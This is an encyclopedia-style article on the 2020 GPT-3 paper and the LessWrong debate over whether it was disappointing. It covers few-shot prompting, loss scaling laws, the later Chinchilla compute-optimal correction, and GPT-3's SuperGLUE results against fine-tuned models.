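# Readings of the 2020 GPT-3 paper as disappointing, and the replies they drew

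## The GPT-3 paper and the argument it started on LessWrong

The AI company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that predicts how a text continues, in a paper released in late May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the model could attempt dozens of language tasks with only a few worked examples in its input. Within days, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) responded with "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" on LessWrong, a forum whose members write a great deal about artificial intelligence. He thought OpenAI had shown little more than a larger version of its previous model, GPT-2. Several readers who replied accepted the same numbers but drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

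### Prediction, parameters and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over a large body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the network, to make that token slightly more probable. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

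Loss is the average error of these predictions. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to xᵢ, the token that in fact came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which (with natural logarithms) is e raised to the power L. One can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty at each step. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text older than the modern internet, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3. The best earlier result without training on that collection was GPT-2's 35.8.

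Better prediction matters because a good guess at the next word often requires something that looks like knowledge. Melanie Subbiah, one of the paper's authors, illustrated this in slides with examples from a talk by her colleague Alec Radford. A good model should give "4" a higher probability than "5" after "2 + 2 =", and "1 star" a higher probability than "5 stars" after a sentence that calls a film terrible. The first example is arithmetic and the second is a standard research task, judging whether a text is favourable, but the model does both only by predicting text.

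### Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

In 2020, the usual way to apply a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training its parameters further on examples of that task. According to Brown and colleagues, this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuned models held most of the best benchmark scores, but every new task needed a new dataset, and a model could score well by picking up accidental regularities in that dataset. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that people can usually learn a new language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples.

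Few-shot prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts the examples in the input. nostalgebraist explained it with capital cities. A plain prompt contains a question about the capital of France, with the answer left blank. A few-shot prompt contains the same question for France, Spain and Lithuania, with the answers Paris, Madrid and Vilnius, and ends with an unanswered question about Brazil. The model continues this text as it would any other, and the natural continuation is the capital of Brazil.

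K is the number of worked examples in the prompt. The few-shot prompt about capitals has K = 3 by the paper's definition, because the question about Brazil comes without an answer; nostalgebraist counted that question too and got four. K = 0 is zero-shot and K = 1 is one-shot. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses the term "in-context learning" for improvement that comes from material in the prompt. It calls the whole arrangement "meta-learning", in which the model acquires a broad set of skills in training and then uses them to adapt to the task in the prompt.

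### What GPT-2 had shown in 2019

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019. It was a transformer, a type of network introduced two years earlier for machine translation, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers tested it on standard language tasks without training it for them or giving it examples. To get a summary, for instance, they added "tl;dr" after a text and took whatever the model wrote next.

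GPT-2's scores were mostly poor. Brown and colleagues cite 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and 55 points on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, where the best system by 2020 scored more than 35 points higher. People were impressed that a text predictor could do these things at all. nostalgebraist compared it to a child prodigy, whose performance is impressive given how little preparation the child has had. He thought GPT-2 had shown that simply enlarging a transformer produces remarkable results, however crude that sounds as a research programme.

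Other groups had acted on that lesson before GPT-3 appeared. Megatron-LM had about 8 billion parameters, T5 had 11 billion and Turing-NLG had 17 billion. So by May 2020 a reader could expect GPT-3 to be either another surprise as large as GPT-2 or another step in the scaling that several laboratories were already doing. The model's size did not surprise everyone. In March 2019, one LessWrong commenter had guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. He was right on both counts, though he also expected it to handle pictures, which it did not.

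### The design of the paper

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 on its own refers to the largest. Most of the models are roughly two or three times the size of the one before, but the largest is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so the curves in the paper have only one point above 13 billion. The architecture is the same as GPT-2's, except that in alternate layers the network relates each token only to nearby tokens instead of to all the tokens before it.

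Earlier work had suggested a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or computing power, in which loss falls smoothly as models grow. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" used eight models of different sizes to test whether this still held, and whether scores on downstream tasks (tests other than next-token prediction, such as question answering) improved as loss fell.

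Every model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources.

| Source | Share of training mix | Passes over the source | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages collected by following links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 (a second such collection) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
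| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

OpenAI cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled better sources and removing near-duplicates. It also drew more heavily on the sources it considered good, so the models went through Wikipedia more than three times during training but through less than half of the remaining Common Crawl pages.

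Web text can contain questions from the benchmarks used to test a model. Brown and colleagues tried to remove these overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They later estimated the effect on the results and judged it minimal for most datasets. Where it looked larger, they flagged the result or left it out.

The tests had three conditions, and in none of them did the parameters change:

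- Zero-shot: the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. The authors thought this "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what format an answer should take.
- One-shot: the prompt adds one worked example. People often explain tasks to each other this way, for instance when they hire workers online to label data.
- Few-shot: the prompt holds as many examples as fit into the context window, the 2,048 tokens that the model can process at once. That usually meant 10 to 100.

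"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" drew the K examples for each test question at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice questions, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, usually correcting for length. On open questions, the model wrote out its answer. The paper emphasized the few-shot results most, although it regarded one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, as the fairest comparison with human performance.

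"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tests, but none for a fine-tuned GPT-3. It describes fine-tuning as possible in principle and leaves it to future work, because its focus is on a model that needs no preparation for a particular task. The fine-tuned baselines therefore come from other, much smaller models.

### How the argument began

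nostalgebraist first wrote about the paper on Tumblr, where another user, argumate, had asked him how GPT-3 compared with GPT-2. He warned that he had not yet read it very carefully. A second Tumblr post followed, in which he discussed a figure that he had missed on his first reading and went on to the paper's tests of invented words and arithmetic. He then combined the two posts on LessWrong. A comment dated 30 May, in another thread on the same forum, already links to the result.

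He was not sceptical of language models in general. He had worked with GPT-2 since OpenAI released the smallest version, had fine-tuned it on at least eleven collections of text, and ran a Tumblr bot built on the largest version. By his count, the bot had made over 5,000 posts. For each one it generated 10 to 20 candidates, and a second model scored them by how well readers were likely to respond. He told other commenters that this experience made him harder to impress. He had come to know GPT-2 as a kind of "character" that stayed much the same as the model grew from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and he was waiting for evidence that GPT-3, with 175 billion, was a different one.

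In the comments, nostalgebraist granted that, name aside, this was "a perfectly decent scaling-up-transformers paper", and said he was being critical to head off hype. He thought people would assume, wrongly in his view, that GPT-3 was as big an advance as GPT-2 had been. One commenter disliked this sort of "hype management". From the name "GPT-3", he had expected something like GPT-2 but one step further, and the paper delivered about that. If nostalgebraist had expected a break with the past, the commenter thought, his expectations were at fault. The commenter valued the post more as an expert's research taste than as an attempt to steer what a group believes.

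nostalgebraist mostly agreed about hype management but thought that a factual dispute remained. The paper presented few-shot learning as an exciting new capability that properly emerged only at the new scale. He had predicted that readers would be too impressed by it, and he named two who seemed to him to bear this out: dxu, a forum member, and gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. It is less clear that there was much hype to head off outside such circles. Gwern (2020), in *Scaling Hypothesis*, recalled that the release met with "remarkably little interest from researchers".

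### The two readings

nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 repeated the point of GPT-2 with bigger numbers. GPT-2 was arguably a fundamental advance because people did not yet know what very large transformers could do, but by 2020 they knew. In his view, the paper used its new element, examples in the prompt, mainly to raise scores on standard benchmarks, where GPT-3 still often scored below fine-tuned models. He had never cared about such benchmarks for their own sake. He had found GPT-2's results on them charming because nobody had built it for them, but he thought that charm was lost once a laboratory pursued the scores directly, and the results then had to be judged on their own merits. He would have considered it important to show that a model can pick up a new task on the fly, as a person does. But "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" seemed to him to give this oddly little attention, since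 it repeatedly plotted performance against model size and only twice against the number of examples.

Other readers saw the continuation of the trend as the discovery itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, read the GPT-2 paper as predicting that the same architecture would show more impressive and more general abilities as it grew. The GPT-3 paper had tested that prediction at more than ten times the size of any comparable model, and the prediction had held. For dxu, the main news was what the results implied about future models. If few-shot performance keeps improving with size, a mediocre score in 2020 matters less than the direction of the curve, and on several tasks dxu saw performance rise sharply after smaller models had made little progress. In dxu's view, BERT, a 2018 model that had quickly changed how researchers worked, was a poor comparison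 because its paper introduced a new training method, whereas the GPT-3 paper tested an existing method at a scale nobody had reached.

### Reception

One commenter noted that the post had drawn many downvotes, unlike nostalgebraist's earlier posts, and thought this undeserved because it was well argued and civil. When dxu first replied, the most upvoted comment was Kokotajlo's, which disagreed with the post. Another commenter likened nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stereotypical hostile academic referee. One reader disagreed with much of the post but upvoted it, reasoning that excitement would be hollow if it could not withstand criticism. The votes did not all favor one side, and a comment by gwern fell to about −20, low enough for the site to hide it.

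The paper got a warmer reception in a separate LessWrong thread, "OpenAI announces GPT-3". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, posted a draft of his summary there on 30 May, in a comment that reached 19 points. The finished version, newsletter number 102, appeared on 3 June and reached 38 points. It also links to nostalgebraist's post. Shah explained the idea behind the paper as being that language is so varied that a model can predict it well only by adapting to the text it is given, so a good language model will already be a meta-learner, and a user needs only to prime it with examples.

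Shah called the results a powerful demonstration of an idea he had long heard people suggest quietly, that ordinary training on sufficiently diverse tasks could lead to general reasoning abilities. He raised an objection that nostalgebraist had also pressed, asking why a model should need fifty examples of addition to work out that the task is addition. Shah did not know what was going on inside the model, but he answered that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, so some general ability seemed to be growing with size. He also saw some support for a concern in AI safety research about networks that learn to optimise for goals of their own. He thought the paper showed evidence that networks can learn to reason generally, but not that they search for ways to achieve an objective.

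The argument reached a wider audience through Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex shared many readers with LessWrong. He published "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post" on 10 June, and a recorded reading, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), came out two days later. Alexander said he was no expert and summarized questions others had raised, especially gwern and nostalgebraist. He broadly trusted both of them on AI, but they disagreed about what GPT-3 meant, and he did not resolve their disagreement.

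## Whether the smooth loss curve was news

Critics and defenders of the GPT-3 paper agreed about its most orderly result, the relation between a model's loss and the computing power used to train it. When Brown and colleagues plotted one against the other, the best results lay almost on a straight line, and GPT-3's loss was close to what one would expect from the smaller models. While nostalgebraist saw this as a familiar trend continuing, several people who replied to him had been less sure that it would.

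### The line and its slope

The figure has a curve for each of 14 models. Eight are the models that the paper is about, and the other six are much smaller, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Each curve follows one training run from left to right, with the loss falling as the run uses more computing power and the model sees more text. A small model's loss levels off early, after which a bigger model does better for the same computing power. The straight line runs along the bottom of the curves, so it gives roughly the lowest loss that any of the models could reach with a given amount of computing power.

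*The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern's essay on GPT-3, quotes the formula for the line as

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

C is the computing power used in training, or compute, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, and training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. L is the loss in nats per token, meaning that the loss is defined with the natural logarithm. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log 2.57 − 0.048 log C, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

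The slope is shallow. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895, so it removes roughly a tenth of whatever loss is left. Doubling the compute removes about 3%. For GPT-3 the formula gives about 1.73, and to halve that by following the same line OpenAI would have needed nearly two million times as much compute. (The line cannot go on forever in any case. Loss would approach zero, and nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly.)

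The 1.73 figure was read off the trend line, not measured separately on the model. But Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and saw only a "slight (if any) departure" from it.

### The forecast of January 2020

The trend that they extended came from OpenAI's own earlier work, and some of the same people did both. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described the results of training many transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

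- L ∝ N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode tokens and their positions
- L ∝ D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens in the training data
- L ∝ C^(−0.050), where C is compute, divided in the best way between a larger model and more training

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies loss by about 0.95. Other design choices hardly mattered. For example, a very wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

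With its constant filled in, Kaplan and colleagues' compute law is about L = 2.66 · C^(−0.050), which is nearly the formula in the GPT-3 paper. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, it gives a loss of 1.76, while the GPT-3 paper's formula gives 1.73. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because the two papers used different text and counted compute slightly differently, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on tokenization. Still, they had fitted their formula to models no bigger than GPT-2, and it was about right for GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times the size.

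"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated where the smooth fall in loss would stop, based on a conflict between two of its laws. The paper advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, with only about twice the data for ten times the compute. But a model can learn only so much from a given dataset, so the data law sets a minimum loss. With data growing so slowly, that minimum falls roughly as C^(−0.03), where C is compute, while the compute law has loss falling as C^(−0.05). The predicted loss would eventually drop below the minimum, so the laws must break down before then.

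Kaplan and colleagues put that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, and thought the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that 1.7 nats per token might be roughly the true unpredictability of natural language, in which case a model that reached it would have learned everything that text can reliably teach.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted the loss trend and also gave a reason why it might bend, at a scale that looked many orders of magnitude beyond the small models in its experiments. GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and about 1.73 nats, nearly reached that scale, so it was a harder test of the trend than it seems in hindsight.

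### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

nostalgebraist took his main evidence from the paper's own list of ever larger transformers, to which GPT-3 added one more. In his view any of the last three large models on it deserved the name "GPT-3" just as much, and just as little.

In the comments he called the trend in loss "remarkably smooth and predictable", pointed to OpenAI's earlier paper on it, and agreed that it continued to 175 billion parameters. He mentioned it mainly to contrast it with the few-shot scores, which looked much less regular to him. When dxu asked what he would have predicted for a model of this size, he said he would certainly have expected better language modelling, simply by extrapolating from GPT-2 and the larger models that followed it.

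Nostalgebraist even accepted Kokotajlo's reply that the result had confirmed a prediction, which he called "an already familiar, though previously untested, prediction". He stressed that the prediction was familiar, while Kokotajlo stressed that nobody had tested it.

dxu was not satisfied with this. Anyone can say that existing trends will persist to some unknown degree, and in dxu's view nostalgebraist had offered no more than that: he had no stated view of where performance might flatten, so no result could have surprised him. As a complaint about downstream tasks this has some force. It is weaker for loss, where a published formula existed and gave nearly the right number. But nostalgebraist had not written down beforehand how far he trusted the formula, and after the event it is easy to remember having trusted it.

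Not everyone trusted the curve. Brown and colleagues give an example from LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. One record-holding model had been twice the size of its predecessor but scored only 1.5 points higher, and other specialists had concluded in print that making hardware and datasets larger by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without any examples in its prompt. LAMBADA measures something close to plain next-word prediction, so the specialists' doubt concerned nearly the same thing that the loss curve describes.

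### What gwern had expected

gwern made more of GPT-3 than almost anyone else in the argument, and he admits that he had doubted the trend too. His essay first went out with *May 2020 News* (2020), an issue of his monthly newsletter, and he has added to it since. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he writes that he had expected a model of closer to 100 billion parameters. From the results of Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and a few others, he had also thought that the curves "had started to bend", whatever the papers on scaling laws said, and that by 100 billion it might be hard to justify going on. GPT-3 was well past that size and he could see no bend. He concluded that it would be both possible and useful to go to trillions of parameters.

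The strong form of the hypothesis in the title is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear by itself because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

A slowly falling loss supports this only if later reductions matter more than earlier ones, and gwern argues that they do. A model that learns only how common each letter is cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning spelling, punctuation and which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. Later gains are tiny and come from harder things. His example is a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader notices the mistake, yet a model that always got such pronouns right would lower its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. The estimate he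 uses for people is about 0.7 bits per character. To close the remaining gap, a model would have to learn the causes, plans and motives that it still gets wrong.

gwern had known this argument for a long time and had never found it convincing. It felt to him "too much like a magic trick". Perhaps a model with a low enough loss would have to understand what it reads, but reaching that loss might take more text than exists, or networks of an impossible size. GPT-3 changed his mind about whether real models could get there.

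*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and mistakenly concludes that GPT-3 halved it. The 3.3 is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10), while GPT-3's 1.73 appears to be in nats, like the formula it comes from. GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter, and even that figure compares results on different collections of text. Correcting the error strengthens gwern's argument. He asks what a further drop of about 30%, which the formula gives for a thousand times GPT-3's compute, would bring if a 50% drop brought so much. If a drop of only a quarter was enough to bring GPT-3's abilities, the next 30% ought to look even more promising.

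He also watched whether other laboratories acted as if they had learned something. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the announcement, nobody had come near GPT-3, and no other model had even passed Turing-NLG in size. gwern blamed a lack of conviction, though five months is a short time to plan, pay for and train a model of that size.

### How far the result should have moved anyone

Two commenters on nostalgebraist's post gave numbers for how the paper had changed their minds. One had half believed in scaling beforehand but suspected "deep down" that some catch would turn up. Their changes are easy to compare in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence was if the claim is true than if it is false.

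| Claim | Before | After | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models will keep scaling (first commenter) | 60% | 90% | 6 |
| Some form of transformative AI is within five years (first commenter) | 20% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Current techniques will scale to superintelligence (second commenter) | under 30% | over 60% | more than 3.5 |

The first commenter said that the paper had mostly changed "my gut" and had not changed these probabilities much, but a factor of 6 in the odds is a large change. Suppose another reader had already been 95% sure that language models would keep scaling, and took the result as equally strong evidence. That reader's odds would rise from 19:1 to 114:1, and the probability from 95% to just over 99%. The two readers agree completely about the evidence, but the first has moved by thirty points and the second by four. Much of the quarrel between nostalgebraist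 and Kokotajlo could come from a similar difference in how confident they were beforehand.

Kaplan and colleagues had found trends over more than seven orders of magnitude with no sign of a bend, which gave a careful reader in May 2020 a strong reason to expect the next step to look the same. Their own estimate of where the laws would fail, the doubts about LAMBADA, and gwern's impression of the models in between were reasons to be less sure. A figure like the first commenter's 60% seems too low for anyone who had read the scaling paper closely, and 95% seems a little high, which would make the loss curve modest news.

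The smooth curve was also news only about loss. The first commenter changed their view of transformative AI much less, which was sensible because that depends on many things besides a falling loss. The second commenter's larger change of view came from the sudden improvements that dxu saw in some tasks and from GPT-3's apparent ability to reason about things other than language, rather than from the loss curve. The commenter had tried several ways of getting GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic and had always failed.

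### The argument returns in 2021

The same disagreement came up again in 2021, in a debate about whether AI progress is gradual. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, held that it mostly is and that extending existing trends can forecast a good deal. A participant who sympathised with him had charted the best perplexity on Penn Treebank over the years. The chart showed a visible drop with GPT-3, but he judged that ordinary progress would have reached the same level in another year or two. He suspected that people were so impressed because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he soon retracted the word "marketing".

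gwern replied that the marketing had consisted of putting out a paper, without so much as a tweet, and that much of the first reaction had sounded like the title of nostalgebraist's post. GPT-3 had its impact, he thought, because the trend went on when nearly everyone who dismissed simple scaling expected it to stop. Trends are not laws of physics, and in his view each one lasts only as long as new advances keep arriving to replace those that have run out.

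He also argued that perplexity is almost no guide to what a model can do. He challenged the believers in smooth progress to name the perplexity at which a model would solve a particular benchmark, pay for its own running costs or break into computers, and he did not think anyone could. The participant with the chart replied that he had only called the result predictable, not dull. Another objection was that it seems a bit suspicious if the quantity that jumps is always the one nobody can measure.

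gwern's position here is closer to nostalgebraist's than either might have liked. If a point on the loss curve means so little by itself, then one more point on it is not much of a discovery, and the case for GPT-3 has to rest on what the lower loss brought with it. They disagreed about whether it had brought anything new.

### The 2022 correction

The loss curve held, but the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data turned out to be wasteful. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that model size grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, where C is compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the building of very large models such as GPT-3 to that advice. The survey also notes that the advice seems to contradict the 2020 laws, in which a given percentage increase in data lowers loss more than the same increase in parameters. Kaplan and colleagues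 still favoured larger models because a larger model reaches any given loss after fewer tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice on more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which one had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Both model size and data should then grow as C^0.50.
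- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size of the model within each, and looked for the size at which loss was lowest. This gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data.
- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, and the other terms are the costs of a finite model and a finite amount of training. The exponents came out as 0.46 and 0.54.

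So model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues explain the difference from the 2020 result partly by the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all their runs and recorded losses along the way. Loss partway through a schedule is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end there, so training on less data looked worse than it was, which distorted the estimate of how data should grow. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, and the relation between compute and the best model size seems to curve slightly as models grow.

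OpenAI had followed the older advice and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should have had about 4 trillion tokens, which would have taken 12 to 14 times as much compute. Their figures imply, very roughly, that OpenAI could have got a better model from the same compute by training about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

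Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75 (lower is better). Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on this result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which might have included some of the test material. The comparison with GPT-3 is less even, since Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute, and on LAMBADA without examples the gap was small, 77.4% to 76.2%.

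The 2020 line is still an accurate record of what OpenAI got from one way of allocating compute, though Chinchilla showed that a different allocation gets better results from the same compute. This correction weakens both "just a bigger GPT-2" and gwern's trillions of parameters, because both imply that size is what matters. By Chinchilla's estimate, a trillion-parameter model is unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than about 300 times GPT-3's compute.

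It also suggests why loss need not stop falling at 10,000 petaflop/s-days. The conflict that Kaplan and colleagues found came from data growing too slowly. If data grows with compute as C^0.50, the lowest loss their data law allows falls as about C^(−0.048), nearly as fast as the compute law, and the two lines meet much later, if at all. This estimate is rough because it mixes two sets of fits, but it suggests that the predicted breakdown had more to do with how they scaled data with compute than with the nature of language.

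Later work has also questioned the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which rebuilt part of the original data to repeat the analysis, cites research according to which size and data should indeed grow roughly in proportion, but better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. In practice, developers have used far more tokens per parameter than the rule suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts Llama 3 70B, with its reported 15 trillion tokens, at more than 10 times the Chinchilla amount, and the much smaller OLMo-7B at 17.5 times. Training a small model for so long is a poor way to minimise loss for a given training budget, but the model needs less compute each time someone uses it, an advantage that Hoffmann and colleagues had already claimed for Chinchilla.

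### From surprise to planning tool

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was using smooth loss curves for planning. In its technical report of March 2023, the company described fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main training run began, its researchers used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code, and the prediction was accurate. The constant plays the same role as E in the Chinchilla formula, so the forecast no longer assumed that loss would keep falling in a straight line.

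GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was mainly an advance in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI described it as its largest model so far, with broader knowledge and more natural conversation. The reception was mixed. It cost far more to use than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and scored lower on competition mathematics than smaller OpenAI models that reason step by step before they answer. Some commentators concluded that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

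The 2020 formula is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because it predicts only a tenth less loss for ten times the compute. A large and expensive model that seemed a little better all round is therefore not evidence of a bend in the curve. OpenAI published no loss curve for GPT-4.5 that would show whether there was one.

The models that beat it owed much of their strength to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. This improvement may not show up in next-token loss at all. Better methods also lower the compute needed for a given result. *May 2020 News* cites an estimate from the same month as GPT-3 that researchers needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from that year. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came entirely from better use of the same compute budget. A plot of loss against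 compute for one family of models leaves out such gains because every model in it uses nearly the same method.

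## The SuperGLUE gap to fine-tuned models

Although nostalgebraist cared little for benchmarks, he used one as evidence that GPT-3 was a minor advance. On SuperGLUE, the paper's main comparison with fine-tuned models, GPT-3 scored about as well as BERT-Large, a 2018 model with roughly one five-hundredth as many parameters. The best fine-tuned system scored 17 points higher than GPT-3, whose score was the best that prompting had achieved on the test.

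### What SuperGLUE tests

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put together the eight English tasks in *SuperGLUE* to replace GLUE, an earlier collection that had become too easy. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. For SuperGLUE, they looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing systems could not.

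One of the tasks, COPA, is about causes and effects. A sample item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising (the correct answer) or that the grass was cut. Random guessing would get half of these questions right.

The test scores in the table come from Brown and colleagues, and the training set sizes come from Wang and colleagues. Where a task has two scores, the first counts answers that are exactly right, and the second is F1, which penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The average weights each task equally.

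| Task | What the system has to do | Training examples | GPT-3, 32 examples | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 400 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 101,000 | 90.2 / 91.1 | 71.3 / 72.0 | 92.5 / 93.3 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
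| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 9,427 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | 250 | 75.6 / 52.0 | 83.6 / 75.7 | 96.9 / 93.9 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 2,500 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| MultiRC | Mark every proposed answer to a question as true or false | 5,100 | 30.5 / 75.4 | 24.1 / 70.0 | 62.3 / 88.2 |
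| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Average | | about 125,000 in all | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3's scores varied very widely between SuperGLUE tasks. On COPA and ReCoRD, it came within three points of the best system, and its COPA score was high enough for second place on the public leaderboard. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, it did no better than chance. One WiC item pairs "Room and board" with "He nailed boards across the windows", where "board" has different meanings.

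Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 tended to do poorly when it had to compare two pieces of text. WiC, RTE and CB all require this, and together they account for about 60% of the gap between GPT-3's average and the best system's. COPA and ReCoRD are much closer to what a language model does in training, because the model only has to pick the most probable of several continuations.

The two scores for CB also differ a lot. F1 on this task is the plain average over three classes, one of which is rare. A system would score about 52 if it handled two classes fairly well and almost never recognised the third.

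### Why matching BERT looked bad

nostalgebraist pointed out that researchers had created SuperGLUE because transformers had made the old benchmark too easy, and GPT-3 was "so little of an advance" that it did not even do very well on the new one. In his words, it "just does okay with its dominant hand tied behind its back". The tied hand is presumably fine-tuning, which he expected to stay well ahead of prompting on most tasks. He also presumed that a fine-tuned model of GPT-3's size would have made the gap look even larger.

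In a later review of his own post, he put the objection more sharply. He wrote that it is underwhelming for a model with 175 billion parameters to do as well as BERT, and that the result is, if anything, "an inadvertent argument against prompting as a technique". A small fine-tuned model already had the knowledge of language that these tasks require. So either GPT-3 had little more of that knowledge, which is hard to believe given how much better it predicted text, or prompting was a poor way to extract it.

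The score surprised at least one commenter in the thread, who had read gwern's glowing review but not the paper and had fully expected GPT-3 to beat the best systems on a benchmark like SuperGLUE. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, noted that GPT-3 had beaten specially trained models on some tasks, but named SuperGLUE as an exception.

### How uneven the comparison was

A reply to that commenter argued that the comparison was not like for like, because GPT-3 used less data and did not need a separately trained model for each task.

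BERT-Large trained on about 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 had 32 in its prompt for each answer. Those 32 usually changed with every question, so the whole test used many more, but the model could not carry anything over from one question to the next. Brown and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with BERT++, a version of BERT-Large that had first trained on another 505,000 labelled examples from two other datasets. BERT++ improved on BERT-Large by roughly as much as GPT-3 improved when given eight examples in the prompt instead of one.

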